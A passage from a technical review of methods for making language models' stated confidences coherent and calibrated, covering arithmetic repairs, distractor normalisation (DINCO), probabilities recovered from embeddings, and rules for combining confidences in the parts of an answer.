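Suppose a model gives 0.7 to "Einstein was born in 1879" and 0.5 to "Einstein was not born in 1879". The second number implies a confidence of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 in the first statement, so the model has given two estimates of the same probability. Averaging them gives corrected confidences of 0.6 for the first statement and 0.4 for the second.

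Now suppose the model gives 0.8 to the exact day and 0.7 to the year. A least-squares repair finds the confidences x for the day and y for the year that minimise

(x − 0.8)² + (y − 0.7)², subject to x ≤ y.

Because the original numbers are in the wrong order, the nearest permitted pair has x and y both equal to the mean of the originals. Both claims get 0.75, and the squared changes add up to 0.005. Raising only the year's confidence to 0.8 would also restore the order, but the squared change would be 0.01.

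When there are more than two levels, the program merges neighbouring levels until none has a higher confidence than a broader one. If the confidences are 0.9 for the day, 0.7 for the month and 0.75 for the year, it first sets the day and month to their mean, 0.8. That is still higher than the year's 0.75, so it sets all three to the mean of their original values, 0.783.

When the confidences in rival answers total more than 1, least squares lowers each by the same amount, but not below zero, so that they total 1. Normalisation divides each by the total. Confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 become 0.65, 0.35 and 0 under least squares, and 0.56, 0.38 and 0.06 under normalisation. Normalisation keeps the ratios and never reduces a non-zero confidence to zero, which is safer when an unlikely answer may be right.

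Correcting confidences to satisfy one rule can break another. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.8 that an event happened on a particular day, 0.7 that it happened in that year, and 0.5 that it did not happen in that year. Lowering the last two by 0.1 each makes them total 1, but the confidence in the year is then 0.6, even further below the confidence in the day, which it should at least equal. Replacing the day and year confidences with their average makes both 0.7, but the year and its negation then total 1.1. Repeating the two steps brings the three confidences closer to 0.667, 0.667 and 0.333, the least-squares solution that satisfies both rules.

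*Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* describes a method of this kind for large sets of forecasts. It averages repeated forecasts of the same event, then corrects small groups of linked forecasts in turn. This reduces the total squared error regardless of how many rounds the program runs or which events turn out to be true. The final forecasts are coherent within each group but not necessarily as a whole.

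Distance can also be measured with losses other than squared change. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) gives conditions under which a loss function has exactly one nearest coherent set, but different losses can give different sets. A logarithmic loss averages the log-odds, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), instead of the probabilities. If the model gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.5 to its negation, this barely changes the result: the claim gets 0.604 instead of 0.6. If the model gives them 0.99 and 0.5, the claim gets 0.91 instead of 0.745. Extreme numbers count for more under this loss, which is a drawback when a model states 99% for almost everything.

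Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that uses arbitrage to adjust a model's contradictory answers to linked questions. They weight the adjustments to keep the last check from having too much influence. They expected the forecaster to work best on negation, because negating a claim twice gives back almost the same sentence.

### What a repair guarantees

A repair can reduce error without any known answers. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) proves that for any incoherent forecast there is a coherent one with a lower penalty in every possible circumstance. The result holds for every proper scoring rule, meaning a penalty that a forecaster minimises on average by reporting their real probability. For the day at 0.8 and the year at 0.7, the total squared errors are:

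| What is true | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Born on that day | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Born that year on another day | 0.730 | 0.625 |
| Born in another year | 1.130 | 1.125 |

The guarantee covers the total squared error, so the error on a single claim can still rise. If the day is right, its squared error rises from 0.040 to 0.063, while the year's falls from 0.090 to 0.063. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* proves that no repair made without known answers is guaranteed to improve the score of one chosen question.

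Confidences can also remain miscalibrated after the repair. Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.8 in every day it gives and 0.7 in every year, and gets 80% of the days and 90% of the years right. The repair sets every confidence to 0.75. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 0.20 to 0.15 for years but grows from 0 to 0.05 for days. The repair changes both confidences equally because the two numbers alone don't show that only the confidence in the year was wrong. It also gives both claims the same confidence, although the year is more likely to be right.

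In a numerical example in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, repairing contradictory confidences lowers the part of the squared error due to miscalibration only from 0.057 to 0.047. When questions with known answers are available, it is therefore better to recalibrate each level first and then repair any remaining contradictions.

Repairs also depend on correct links between claims. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) proves that this kind of repair improves a model's probabilities if the reference distribution, which the model should match, is coherent. It also analyses the case where that distribution is only nearly coherent. A false link breaks the coherence condition. If a tester wrongly assumes that birth in Königsberg implies birth in Russia, the repair worsens two good confidences by changing 0.95 for the city and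 0.30 for the country to 0.625 for both.

### Dividing by the confidence in rival answers

The arithmetic repairs work with claims the user has already rated. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) introduces Distractor-Normalized Coherence (DINCO), in which the model generates competing answers and its confidence in them is used to correct its confidence in its original answer.

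Wang and Stengel-Eskin's correction rests on the hypothesis that when a model has little information on a topic, merely including a claim in the prompt raises the model's confidence in it. A model with no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% confidence that he was born in 1980 and, in another conversation, 60% that he was born in 1990. Wang and Stengel-Eskin assume that this suggestibility multiplies the confidence in every rival claim by about the same factor. The underlying confidences in a complete set of rival claims must total 1, so the total of the stated confidences estimates the factor, and dividing each stated confidence by it removes the bias.

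To test the hypothesis, they had Qwen3-8B rate its confidence in ten answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions, one answer at a time. As the hypothesis predicts, the ten ratings added up to more on questions the model got wrong than on those it got right, in both mean and median. The totals would have been lower on the questions it got wrong if it gave every answer low confidence whenever it lacked information, and similar on both if its errors were mostly firm misconceptions. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern as Qwen3-8B on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for frontier models.

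The evidence is indirect because a wrong answer is only a rough sign of missing information. Many questions the model got right also had totals above 1, which Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute to lucky guesses. The trivia test measured confidence with P(True) rather than with a number the model wrote.

The method has five steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. It generates rival answers. With access to token probabilities, the researchers use beam search, which follows several probable continuations at once and returns distinct answers. Otherwise, they ask the model for a list. For a claim from a long text, they ask for a plausible but false version of it.
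3. The model rates the answer and each rival in separate conversations.
4. A small language model trained to recognise entailment and contradiction gives each rival two weights. The uniqueness weight is 1 divided by the summed probabilities that the rivals, including this one, entail it. The contradiction weight is the average probability that the rival and the original answer contradict each other, checked in both directions.
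5. A program divides the confidence in the answer by the weighted total:

normalised confidence = confidence in answer ÷ max(1, confidence in answer + Σ confidence in rival × uniqueness × contradiction).

The "max" prevents the correction from raising the confidence when the model finds none of the rivals plausible.

The weights stop the same possibility from counting twice. When Qwen3-8B answered "a gun" to a question about what a film character kept in her cello case, the alternatives included "a jar of pickles" and "a jar of pickled gherkins". Each got a uniqueness weight of about 0.5, so together they counted roughly as one. "A secret weapon" got a contradiction weight of only 0.10, because a gun can be a secret weapon. This matters for levels of specificity because a more general version of an answer does not contradict it. Without the weights, the ECE of the normalised confidence on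 trivia rose from 0.171 to 0.358.

In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4.1 answered that a certain Mufti of Tunisia had served for two years and stated 100% confidence in that answer. In separate conversations, it then stated 100% confidence in each of seven other lengths of service, including the correct answer of three years, and 80% in each of two more. The weighted total was 9.56, so the normalised confidence in the original answer fell to 0.10.

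The final estimate also includes sampled agreement:

DINCO confidence = ½ × sampled agreement + ½ × normalised confidence.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin add this term because models often generate one answer and rate another more highly. On the trivia questions, Qwen3-8B's most probable answer and its highest-rated answer matched only 592 times out of 1,000. If the answer about the Mufti had an agreement of 0.4, its final confidence would be 0.25.

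### How well the correction works

The paper's main results mostly use P(True). The table below shows the versions in which the model writes a number. DINCO uses five rivals and five sampled answers, while the agreement baseline uses ten samples:

| Model and questions | ECE, stated | ECE, agreement | ECE, DINCO | AUROC, stated | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trivia | 0.310 | 0.236 | 0.117 | 0.791 | 0.785 | 0.857 |
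| Qwen3-1.7B, trivia | 0.364 | 0.233 | 0.170 | 0.697 | 0.780 | 0.825 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trivia | 0.226 | 0.065 | 0.037 | 0.773 | 0.808 | 0.857 |
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 0.311 | 0.303 | 0.101 | 0.731 | 0.713 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3-8B, biographies | 0.327 | 0.162 | 0.045 | 0.749 | 0.771 | 0.779 |
| Gemma 3 4B, biographies | 0.482 | 0.197 | 0.120 | 0.648 | 0.787 | 0.808 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | – | 0.220 | 0.161 | – | 0.750 | 0.605 |
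| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | – | 0.170 | 0.079 | – | 0.748 | 0.697 |

DINCO had a lower ECE than sampled agreement in every row. It also separated right answers from wrong ones better for the small open models, but it did so worse for Gemini 2.5 Flash and much worse for GPT-4.1. On these questions, sampled agreement was therefore better for finding a frontier model's errors using text alone. With access to token probabilities, DINCO's AUROC for GPT-4.1 rose to 0.786.

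On trivia with Qwen3-8B and P(True), DINCO with ten calls was better calibrated than agreement among 100 samples, which took 7.6 times as much computation. DINCO also reduced saturation. Two randomly chosen questions had different scores 67% of the time with P(True) and 99.8% of the time with DINCO.

Dividing each confidence by the total can overcorrect if the bias does not multiply every confidence by the same factor. Under the pull towards 0.5 that Zhu and Griffiths propose, a model's stated confidence might be 0.8 times the underlying probability plus 0.1. Suppose one answer has an underlying probability of 0.9 and the remaining 0.1 is split equally among nine alternatives. The stated confidences are then 0.82 for the first answer and about 0.11 for each alternative, a total of 1.80. Division lowers the first answer's confidence to 0.46, about half its underlying probability.

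Normalising each level separately can also create new contradictions. For example, a model might give a day a confidence of 0.8 and the year containing it 0.9, with totals of 1.2 across all the candidate days and 1.8 across all the candidate years. After normalisation, the day has 0.67 and the year 0.50, even though a day cannot be more probable than its year. Wang and Stengel-Eskin did not test ladders of this kind. A cautious approach is to normalise the answers at the finest level and add up those that fall in the same year, or to apply a least-squares repair after normalising.

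### Recovering probabilities from embeddings

In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) looked for coherent probabilities in a model's activations instead of correcting the numbers it writes. They used 1,728 questions about dice, such as the chance of rolling a 5 on a six-sided die, each paired with a question about the opposite event. Dice have known probabilities, so they could measure accuracy as well as coherence.

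For each question, the researchers took the embedding, here the activation at the last token in the final layer of Gemma 2 9B. They used these embeddings to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and rebuilds it. Training alternated between two steps. In the first, the autoencoder compressed the embedding to ten numbers and reconstructed it. In the second, it flipped the sign of the first number, z, and was trained to produce the embedding of the opposite question. The training used neither the true probabilities nor the ones the language model had stated.

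Since flipping z turns an event into its opposite, the researchers treat z as log-odds. After rescaling it, they calculate

P = eᶻ ÷ (1 + eᶻ).

The values for z and −z always add up to 1, but the recovered probabilities can still be slightly incoherent because the network processes the two questions separately and may not give them exactly opposite values of z.

They compared the result with several alternatives on 480 new dice questions. Incoherence is the average distance of a pair's total from 1:

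| Method | Incoherence | Correlation with truth | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.137 | 0.73 | 0.093 |
| Stated numbers, normalised | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.101 |
| Recovered from embeddings | 0.038 | 0.73 | 0.101 |
| Recovered without the second step | 0.346 | 0.72 | 0.114 |
| Linear probe trained on true probabilities | 0.854 | −0.13 | 0.465 |
| Both questions in one prompt, with reasoning | about 0 | 0.81 | 0.07 |

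The second training step clearly matters, and the linear probe fails on new questions despite being nearly perfect on the training set. But the recovered probabilities were no more accurate than the stated ones, and their coherence did not differ significantly from that of the normalised numbers. Letting the model reason about both questions together gave the most accurate results of all. (Normalisation leaves a remainder of 0.002, which is what a single pair with 0 for both events would produce, since a program cannot divide by a total of zero.)

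Zhu and colleagues suggest that critical information may be lost when a model writes a probability as text. Their results support a narrow version of this. The embeddings reflect the relation between an event and its opposite better than the separately written numbers do, but simple division restores that relation. The experiment provides no evidence that the embeddings hold a more accurate probability than the one the model writes. With Llama 3.1 8B, recovering probabilities from the embeddings reduced incoherence from 0.24 to 0.07, but their squared error was higher than that of the stated numbers, at 0.113 compared with 0.097.

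The training does not determine whether a positive z means "likely" or "unlikely". In the final layers of Gemma the direction happened to be right, but at layer 25 the recovered probabilities had a correlation of −0.76 with the true ones. A user would need some known or stated probabilities to check whether the recovered ones are reversed. The method covers only negation so far, and Zhu and colleagues leave the product rule to future work.

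### Asking for several estimates of the same probability

Averaging several guesses by one person can improve accuracy. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested whether a model also does better when it gives several estimates in one reply. The estimates are all of the same probability, unlike the rival answers in a distribution prompt. Jhang asked for five estimates with weights that sum to 1, then took the weighted mean. For the claim that a keen birdwatcher drives a lorry and belongs to a birdwatching club, GPT-6.1 Sol gave estimates from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted mean of 1.925%. When it gave a single estimate, it gave 2%.

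The main study covered six configurations: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-8B, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two levels of reasoning. Five experiments examined anchoring on irrelevant numbers, hindsight, neglect of base rates, the conjunction fallacy, and preference for defaults. Jhang published the hypotheses before collecting the main data. Some of the 45 planned tests checked whether a bias existed, and others checked whether the five-estimate format changed it. Eleven tests confirmed an effect in some direction, but only one effect was clearly larger than the threshold Jhang had set for a meaningful effect.

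That effect was harmful because the models estimated how likely an outcome was after learning that it had happened, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five estimates increased gpt-oss-120b's average error by 10.7 percentage points and reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 4.2 points. In the anchoring experiment, the same request made Qwen3-8B much less sensitive to irrelevant numbers and gpt-oss-120b more sensitive, although Jhang reports these two results as descriptive, not as confirmed effects.

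The format had no confirmed effect on the conjunction fallacy, a violation of monotonicity, but putting the linked claims in one prompt helped slightly. In four configurations, the confidence in "A and B" minus the confidence in B was 2.3 to 3.4 points lower when the model rated the claims in one prompt than when it rated them separately.

A follow-up with four other configurations, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4, separated the effect of requesting weights from the effect of using them. It used problems with exact answers. The first kind required updating a probability on new evidence, and the second gave the same facts in positive or negative terms. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

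| Way of asking | Updating on evidence | Positive and negative wording |
|---|---|---|
| One number | 5.05 | 7.89 |
| Arithmetic reasoning, then one number | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 |

Several estimates made results worse on the first task and better on the second. The weighted format's average gain on the second task came mostly from Gemma 4 and disappeared without that model. Requesting weights increased the errors by 2.75 and 2.05 points, whereas using them instead of a plain average changed the errors by only about 0.05, so the request itself caused the increase. For problems like these, asking the model to work through the arithmetic is a much better choice.

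Changing the order of the estimates did not reliably help either. In exploratory tests, asking GPT-4o mini for a single best estimate first, followed by five in ascending order, roughly halved the difference between its answers to positive and negative wordings. When Jhang tested the two changes separately in a planned experiment on four models, neither had a confirmed overall effect.

The last experiment returned to rival answers, and its results support simple normalisation, which divides each probability by the total. The same four configurations gave probabilities for three options, exactly one of which had to be true. When the prompt required the probabilities to total 100%, the average error after normalisation was 8.7 points, compared with 7.4 points without that requirement. When the model rated each option in a separate conversation, normalisation reduced the error from 8.4 to 7.0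 points. The difference between the last two methods was too small to confirm, and neither reliably improved how often the option rated most probable was correct.

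## Combining confidence in the parts into confidence in the whole

The right way to combine a model's confidences in the parts of an answer into one number depends on what the number should mean. Someone who will publish a biography unchecked needs to know the probability that every claim in it is true. An editor deciding how much checking it needs may care more about the share of claims that are true. These two numbers can differ widely even when the confidence in each claim is perfectly calibrated.

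### What the product, minimum and mean estimate

The product of the confidences is the chance that every part is right, provided that the parts are independent or that each confidence assumes the earlier parts are right. In the second case, it is the product rule applied repeatedly:

P(all right) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁ and A₂) × …

The lowest of the parts' probabilities of being right is an upper bound on the chance that the whole is right, because the parts cannot all be right more often than the least reliable one is. The two are equal only if every other part is right whenever the least reliable one is.

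The mean confidence across the parts is the expected share of parts that are right. This holds however the errors are related, for the same reason that a model's confidences add up to its expected test score. But the mean does not estimate the chance that the whole answer is right.

A lower bound on that chance also holds without independence. The chance that at least one part is wrong can't exceed the sum of the chances that each part is wrong:

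P(at least one wrong) ≤ (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ).

Subtracting both sides from 1 gives the lower bound, and the minimum gives the upper one:

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1) ≤ P(all right) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ).

If the left-hand side is negative, the lower bound is 0. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) gives the same bounds for claims about an AI agent's work.

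For five claims with a confidence of 0.9 each, the values are:

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 5 × 0.9 − 4 | 0.50 |
| Product | 0.9⁵ | 0.59 |
| Minimum | smallest of the five | 0.90 |
| Mean | 4.5 ÷ 5 | 0.90 |

If 100 biographies contain five claims each, and each of the five is right in 90 biographies, there are 50 errors. The number of biographies that are entirely right is 50 if none contains more than one error, about 59 if the errors fall independently, and 90 if they all fall in the same ten biographies. In all three cases, the mean correctly gives the share of claims that are right, which is 90%.

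The minimum and mean are the same here only because the five confidences are equal. If four claims have a confidence of 0.99 and one has 0.54, the mean is still 0.90, but the minimum is 0.54 and the product is 0.52.

### How errors compound

The product falls quickly as the number of parts grows. Ten independent claims at 0.9 are all right only 35% of the time, and twenty only 12%. Small errors in the confidences compound in the same way. Suppose a model states 0.95 for claims that are right 90% of the time, and that the claims are independent:

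| Number of claims | Product of stated confidences | Actual chance that all are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

An error of 0.05 on each claim becomes an error of 0.25 on an answer with ten claims. Saturation makes this worse, because if a model states 1.0 for every claim, the product is 1.0 however long the answer is.

Dependence between the claims often makes the product of their confidences too low. A model that has little information about a person is likely to get several facts about them wrong. Suppose a model makes five claims about each person. It has good information about 80% of the people and gets 98% of the claims about them right, but gets only 58% right for the rest. Overall, 90% of its claims are right. If errors are otherwise independent, all five claims are right for 0.8 × 0.98⁵ + 0.2 × 0.58⁵, or about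 74% of people. The product of five confidences of 0.9 is only 0.59.

Overconfidence in individual claims makes the product of their confidences too high, while ignoring clustered errors makes it too low, so the two mistakes can cancel. A well-calibrated product is therefore weak evidence that the individual confidences are calibrated.

One way to allow for dependence is to ask the model conditional questions, such as "If the first two claims are true, how likely is the third?", although its answers may not be coherent. A Bayesian network uses conditional probabilities for a whole workflow. It gives each stage a chance of success for every combination of successes and failures in the stages it depends on. If the first stage succeeds 80% of the time, and the second succeeds 90% of the time when the first does and 30% when it doesn't, the second succeeds 78% of the time overall.

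Two studies apply such networks to AI agents. *Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines* (2026) models a planner, an evaluator and a generator that answer questions using retrieved documents. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) models an actuarial workflow. Both rely on token probabilities, so neither shows how well a network would work with verbalised confidence.

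### Missing parts and wrong splits

All these calculations assume that the answer is right exactly when every listed part is right. If the list of five claims omits a sixth that the answer also needs, and that claim has an independent 0.80 chance of being right, the chance that the whole answer is right is 0.47 instead of 0.59. The upper limit set by the least likely claim also falls, from 0.90 to 0.80.

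Extra parts cause errors too. If a list contains the same claim twice in different words, each at 0.9, the product counts it twice and gives 0.81 rather than 0.9. The minimum is unaffected. The mean depends on how finely someone splits the answer. Four easy claims at 0.95 and one hard claim at 0.40 have a mean of 0.84. Splitting one of the easy claims into three, each at 0.95, raises the mean to 0.87 although the answer has not changed.

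Sometimes an answer needs only one of its parts to be right. If either of two independent pieces of evidence would establish a conclusion, and each has a 0.9 chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.81, the chance that both are sound, which understates the confidence the conclusion deserves.

Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, measured how often models get the split wrong. They gave nine models questions from MuSiQue, the set of multi-step questions that Matta and colleagues used, along with paragraphs that might contain the facts. In the hardest task, a model had to write the sub-questions, answer them, cite the evidence and say which steps depended on which. The researchers compared the result with the dataset's own breakdown:

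| | Steps found, two-step questions | Steps found, four-step questions | Links found, two-step questions | Links found, four-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 92% | 92% | 81% |
| Qwen3-32B | 92% | 72% | 82% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 59% | 78% | 34% |

On four-step questions, Llama wrote about one step too few on average. Claude wrote slightly more steps than the reference, which would tend to lower the product of its step confidences. A program matched the steps by similarity of meaning, so it may have missed some valid steps that were worded differently.

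Connecting steps is easier for the models than finding them. When Liu and colleagues supplied the correct sub-questions and answers, Claude drew every link between them correctly on 98.6% of the questions, and Llama on 77.8%. A user who already knows the right breakdown would therefore do better to supply it than to ask the model for one.

The researchers then used the breakdowns to estimate confidence in the final answer. Putting the correct graph of steps in the prompt helped little. Calculating confidence over the graph was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but part of this benefit disappeared when they replaced the correct links with ones the models had generated.

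An older method includes a score for the split itself. In *Probabilistic Tree-of-thought Reasoning for Answering Knowledge-intensive Complex Questions*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 turn a question into a tree of sub-questions and answer from the bottom up. At each sub-question that has further ones below it, the model gives three answers: one from the lower answers, one from retrieved documents and one from memory. The method keeps the answer with the highest score. For the answer built from n lower ones, the score is

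(score of the split + sum of the n lower scores + score of the explanation) ÷ (n + 2).

All the scores are average log-probabilities of tokens, so the method does not combine verbalised confidences, and its result is not the probability that the answer is right. The model can recover from a bad split of the question because a direct answer can score higher. On MuSiQue, the method improved the overlap between its answers and the correct ones by 7.3 percentage points over the best comparable earlier method.

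With verbalised confidence, a tester can ask the model directly, "If all five claims are true, how likely is it that the whole answer is right?" Suppose the reply is 0.8 and the chance that all five are true is 0.59. The chance that the whole answer is right is then 0.8 × 0.59, or about 0.47, plus the chance that it is right despite a false claim.

### Multiplying confidence in steps

The multi-step prompt that Xiong and colleagues tested in 2023 is the simplest version of the product rule for verbalised confidence. It tells the model to break the problem into steps, reason through them, state a confidence in each, and then give a final answer. A program multiplies the step confidences:

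confidence in answer = C₁ × C₂ × … × Cₙ.

Xiong and colleagues hoped that looking at each step would help the model notice possible errors and reduce its overconfidence. The prompt that asked for this was not the best of their five on either model they compared. Self-probing did best on GPT-4 and top-k did best on GPT-3.5, and neither requires splitting the question.

Multiplying the step confidences can also reduce overconfidence when they don't distinguish correct steps from faulty ones. If the model states 0.95 for every step, a three-step answer gets 0.86 and an eight-step answer gets 0.66. When the original confidences are too high, lowering them by any method may improve the expected calibration error (ECE). The product will separate right answers from wrong ones only if the low confidences fall on the faulty steps, or if longer solutions are wrong more often.

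Later evidence is more favourable to rating steps separately. Mavi, Jaroria and Sun (2025), in *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks*, compared a single score for a whole response with scores for each step on two multi-step datasets. Scoring each step generally detected errors better, with a relative increase in AUROC of up to 15%. An increase of 15% would, for example, raise AUROC from 0.60 to 0.69.

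The most detailed recent method is the confidence reasoning graph of King and colleagues, which estimates whether an AI agent has completed its task. An agent works through many actions, such as editing a file or running a program, and a user may be unable to tell from the final result whether it succeeded. The method works as follows:

1. A language model starts from the claim that the agent succeeded. It splits this into claims that are each necessary and together sufficient, or restates a vague claim in terms of the particular task. It can refine claims up to five levels deep.
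2. The model collects evidence from the record of the agent's actions and attaches it to the claims at the ends of the branches. It marks each item as supporting the claim, undermining it, or showing that the agent never verified it.
3. In a separate call for each of these final claims, a model reads the evidence and a shortened record, then states the probability that the claim is true.
4. A program multiplies those probabilities.

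Suppose an agent had to fix a loop that skips the last item in a list. It might claim that the new loop processes every item once and that the change introduced no new defects. A successful run of the repaired function supports the first claim, but if the agent gave up on running the project's full tests, the second remains unverified. If the agent's confidence is 0.9 in the first claim and 0.7 in the second, multiplying them gives 0.63 for the whole task, and the user can see that most of the doubt comes from the untested side effects.

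King and colleagues tested the method on 2,094 agent runs, which covered software repairs (73% average success rate), office workflows that use many tools (39%), and long tasks that require special skills (49%). The agents used GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash or MiniMax-M3. Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-5.6 Sol estimated the confidences from the completed records.

The method had the lowest ECE and Brier score on all three benchmarks. It also did best on a measure of how useful the confidences are for deciding whether to accept a result. The baselines included asking directly for a confidence, taking the share of ten true-or-false judgements that were "true", and using another model's token probabilities. The token probabilities appeared well calibrated but were barely better than chance at separating successes from failures.

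One comparison prompt, which told the model to reason through the same kind of breakdown but state only one overall confidence, did not produce the full benefit. After further tests, King and colleagues attributed the benefit to the separate ratings and their combination rather than to the graph alone. This is good evidence that separate ratings can help with agents' work, where the record contains facts to check. It applies less clearly to trivia, where a model often has only its memory to rely on.

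Multiplying the confidences still assumes that the claims are independent once the record is known. King and colleagues instruct the model to split the claims so that this holds, but it may fail to do so. Some of the improvement in calibration may also come from multiplication lowering confidences that were too high. The headline results show a consistent advantage in calibration, Brier score and decisions, but do not establish one in AUROC. In the best version, each estimate costs about $0.04 to $0.07, much less than running the agent again.

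Better ratings of the parts may matter as much as the rule for combining them. *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) tested four ways of getting a model's confidence in simple statements, then combined the results to judge compound answer options. Paired multiple-choice questions worked best overall on both benchmarks, ahead of the verbalised method, which asked in separate calls for a score from 0 to 10 for a statement and for its opposite.

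### Training a model through the product or the minimum

Training could improve the claim confidences, but datasets often say only whether the final answer is right. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, used a combination rule to get around this. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on mathematics problems. The model reasons privately, then writes a solution in several parts with a confidence and a short explanation for each. A program combines the confidences into p, using either the product or the minimum, and gives the model the reward

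reward = y − (p − y)²,

where y is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a given solution, the average reward is highest when p equals the chance that the answer is right. The reward therefore encourages calibration of the combined number but does not directly check any claim.

With the product, this can leave the individual claims overconfident. Wu and colleagues give the example of a wrong ten-step solution with 80% confidence in each step. The product is 11%, which is sensible for a wrong solution, so the reward does little to lower the confidence in any step. With the minimum, at least one step must have a confidence of 11% to reach the same figure, which encourages the model to identify the step most likely to contain the error.

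They tested the models on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition-style problems, and had GPT-5 judge each claim. The calibration error below is smooth ECE, which avoids sorting answers into bins, so it is not directly comparable with ordinary ECE:

| Training | AUROC, whole answer | Calibration error, whole answer | AUROC, claims | Calibration error, claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.715 | 0.632 | 0.617 | 0.456 |
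| Minimum of claim confidences | 0.863 | 0.220 | 0.788 | 0.258 |
| Product of claim confidences | 0.883 | 0.166 | 0.741 | 0.311 |
| One confidence in the whole answer | 0.902 | 0.177 | – | – |

Training with the product gave better confidence in the whole solution, while training with the minimum gave better confidence in the individual claims. The product may have pushed confidence in the claims too high. The product-trained model got 38.5% of its final answers right, and GPT-5 judged 49.7% of the model's claims to be right. If a solution has ten claims and a 38.5% chance of success, giving each claim 0.91 makes the product about right, but 0.91 is far too high for claims that are right only half the time. GPT-5 had the correct final answer when it judged the claims, which may have made it more likely to reject several claims in the same wrong solution.

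Training on one overall confidence worked about as well as training through the product of the claim confidences, with a slightly higher AUROC and a slightly higher calibration error. Splitting the solution into claims therefore did not clearly improve the overall estimate. Its advantage is that it can show which claims are doubtful, although the calibration error for individual claims remained large.

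Wu and colleagues also tried measuring confidence with the critic, a network used in training that predicts final success at each point in the text. Its prediction fell when the model detected a contradiction, but not at the earlier step that caused it. Because each prediction is about whether the solution will eventually succeed, not whether the current step is right, multiplying the predictions would count the same doubt repeatedly.

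### Averaging claims

Averages suit long answers in which some claims can be useful even if others are wrong. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) compared the mean, the minimum, the geometric mean and a rank-weighted average on the same tasks. The mean did best overall. The geometric mean and the weighted average did better in only about a fifth of the combinations of model and scoring method, and using the minimum lowered the correlation with factual accuracy by 0.10 to 0.17 on average.

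That result fits how the study graded each response, which was by averaging the grades of its claims. The mean estimates the same quantity, the share of correct claims. Another rule could do better if a response counted as right only when every claim was right. The comparison also covers scoring methods other than verbalised confidence, including some that measure how well connected each claim is in a graph. Some of these graph scores did very well on biographies but were rarely competitive on the second dataset.

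*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) applies several rules to an agent's confidence in each step, including the last value, the minimum and a misleadingly named "product", which is really the geometric mean. For ten steps at 0.9, the true product is 0.35 and the geometric mean is 0.90. The geometric mean does not shrink just because a run has more steps, so it can rank runs of different lengths, but it does not estimate the chance that every step is right.

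Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, tested a pipeline that can use either the mean or the minimum. GPT-4o mini extracts claims of up to 15 words from a response. Each claim then gets a score:

confidence in claim = α × share of sampled responses containing it + (1 − α) × verification score.

The verification score comes from verbalised confidence on a 14-level scale for closed models and from token probabilities for open models. The researchers choose α separately for each model and dataset where they have held-out questions, and otherwise set it to 0. The pipeline rescales the claim scores using known answers, then combines them if the user needs one number for the response.

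The value of α shows which kind of confidence produced each result. With α at 1, the score is purely sampled agreement, and with α at 0, it is purely verbalised for these two models:

| Model and questions | ECE, one stated confidence with reasoning | ECE, claim-level pipeline | Source of claim confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.310 | 0.006 | Sampled agreement |
| GPT-4o, misconceptions | 0.159 | 0.412 | Verbalised |
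| DeepSeek-R1, trivia | 0.047 | 0.087 | Verbalised |
| DeepSeek-R1, misconceptions | 0.314 | 0.066 | Sampled agreement |

In both rows where the claim scores were verbalised, asking once about the whole answer gave better calibration than combining those scores. The pipeline's ECE of 0.006 came from agreement among samples. In that case, the pipeline was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than the token probability of GPT-4o's ordinary answer (AUROC 0.623 against 0.765). On DeepSeek-R1's trivia answers, the verbalised claim scores had a higher AUROC than the single confidence (0.618 against 0.527). Four comparisons are too few for a general rule, but they do not support splitting short answers into claims just to improve calibration.

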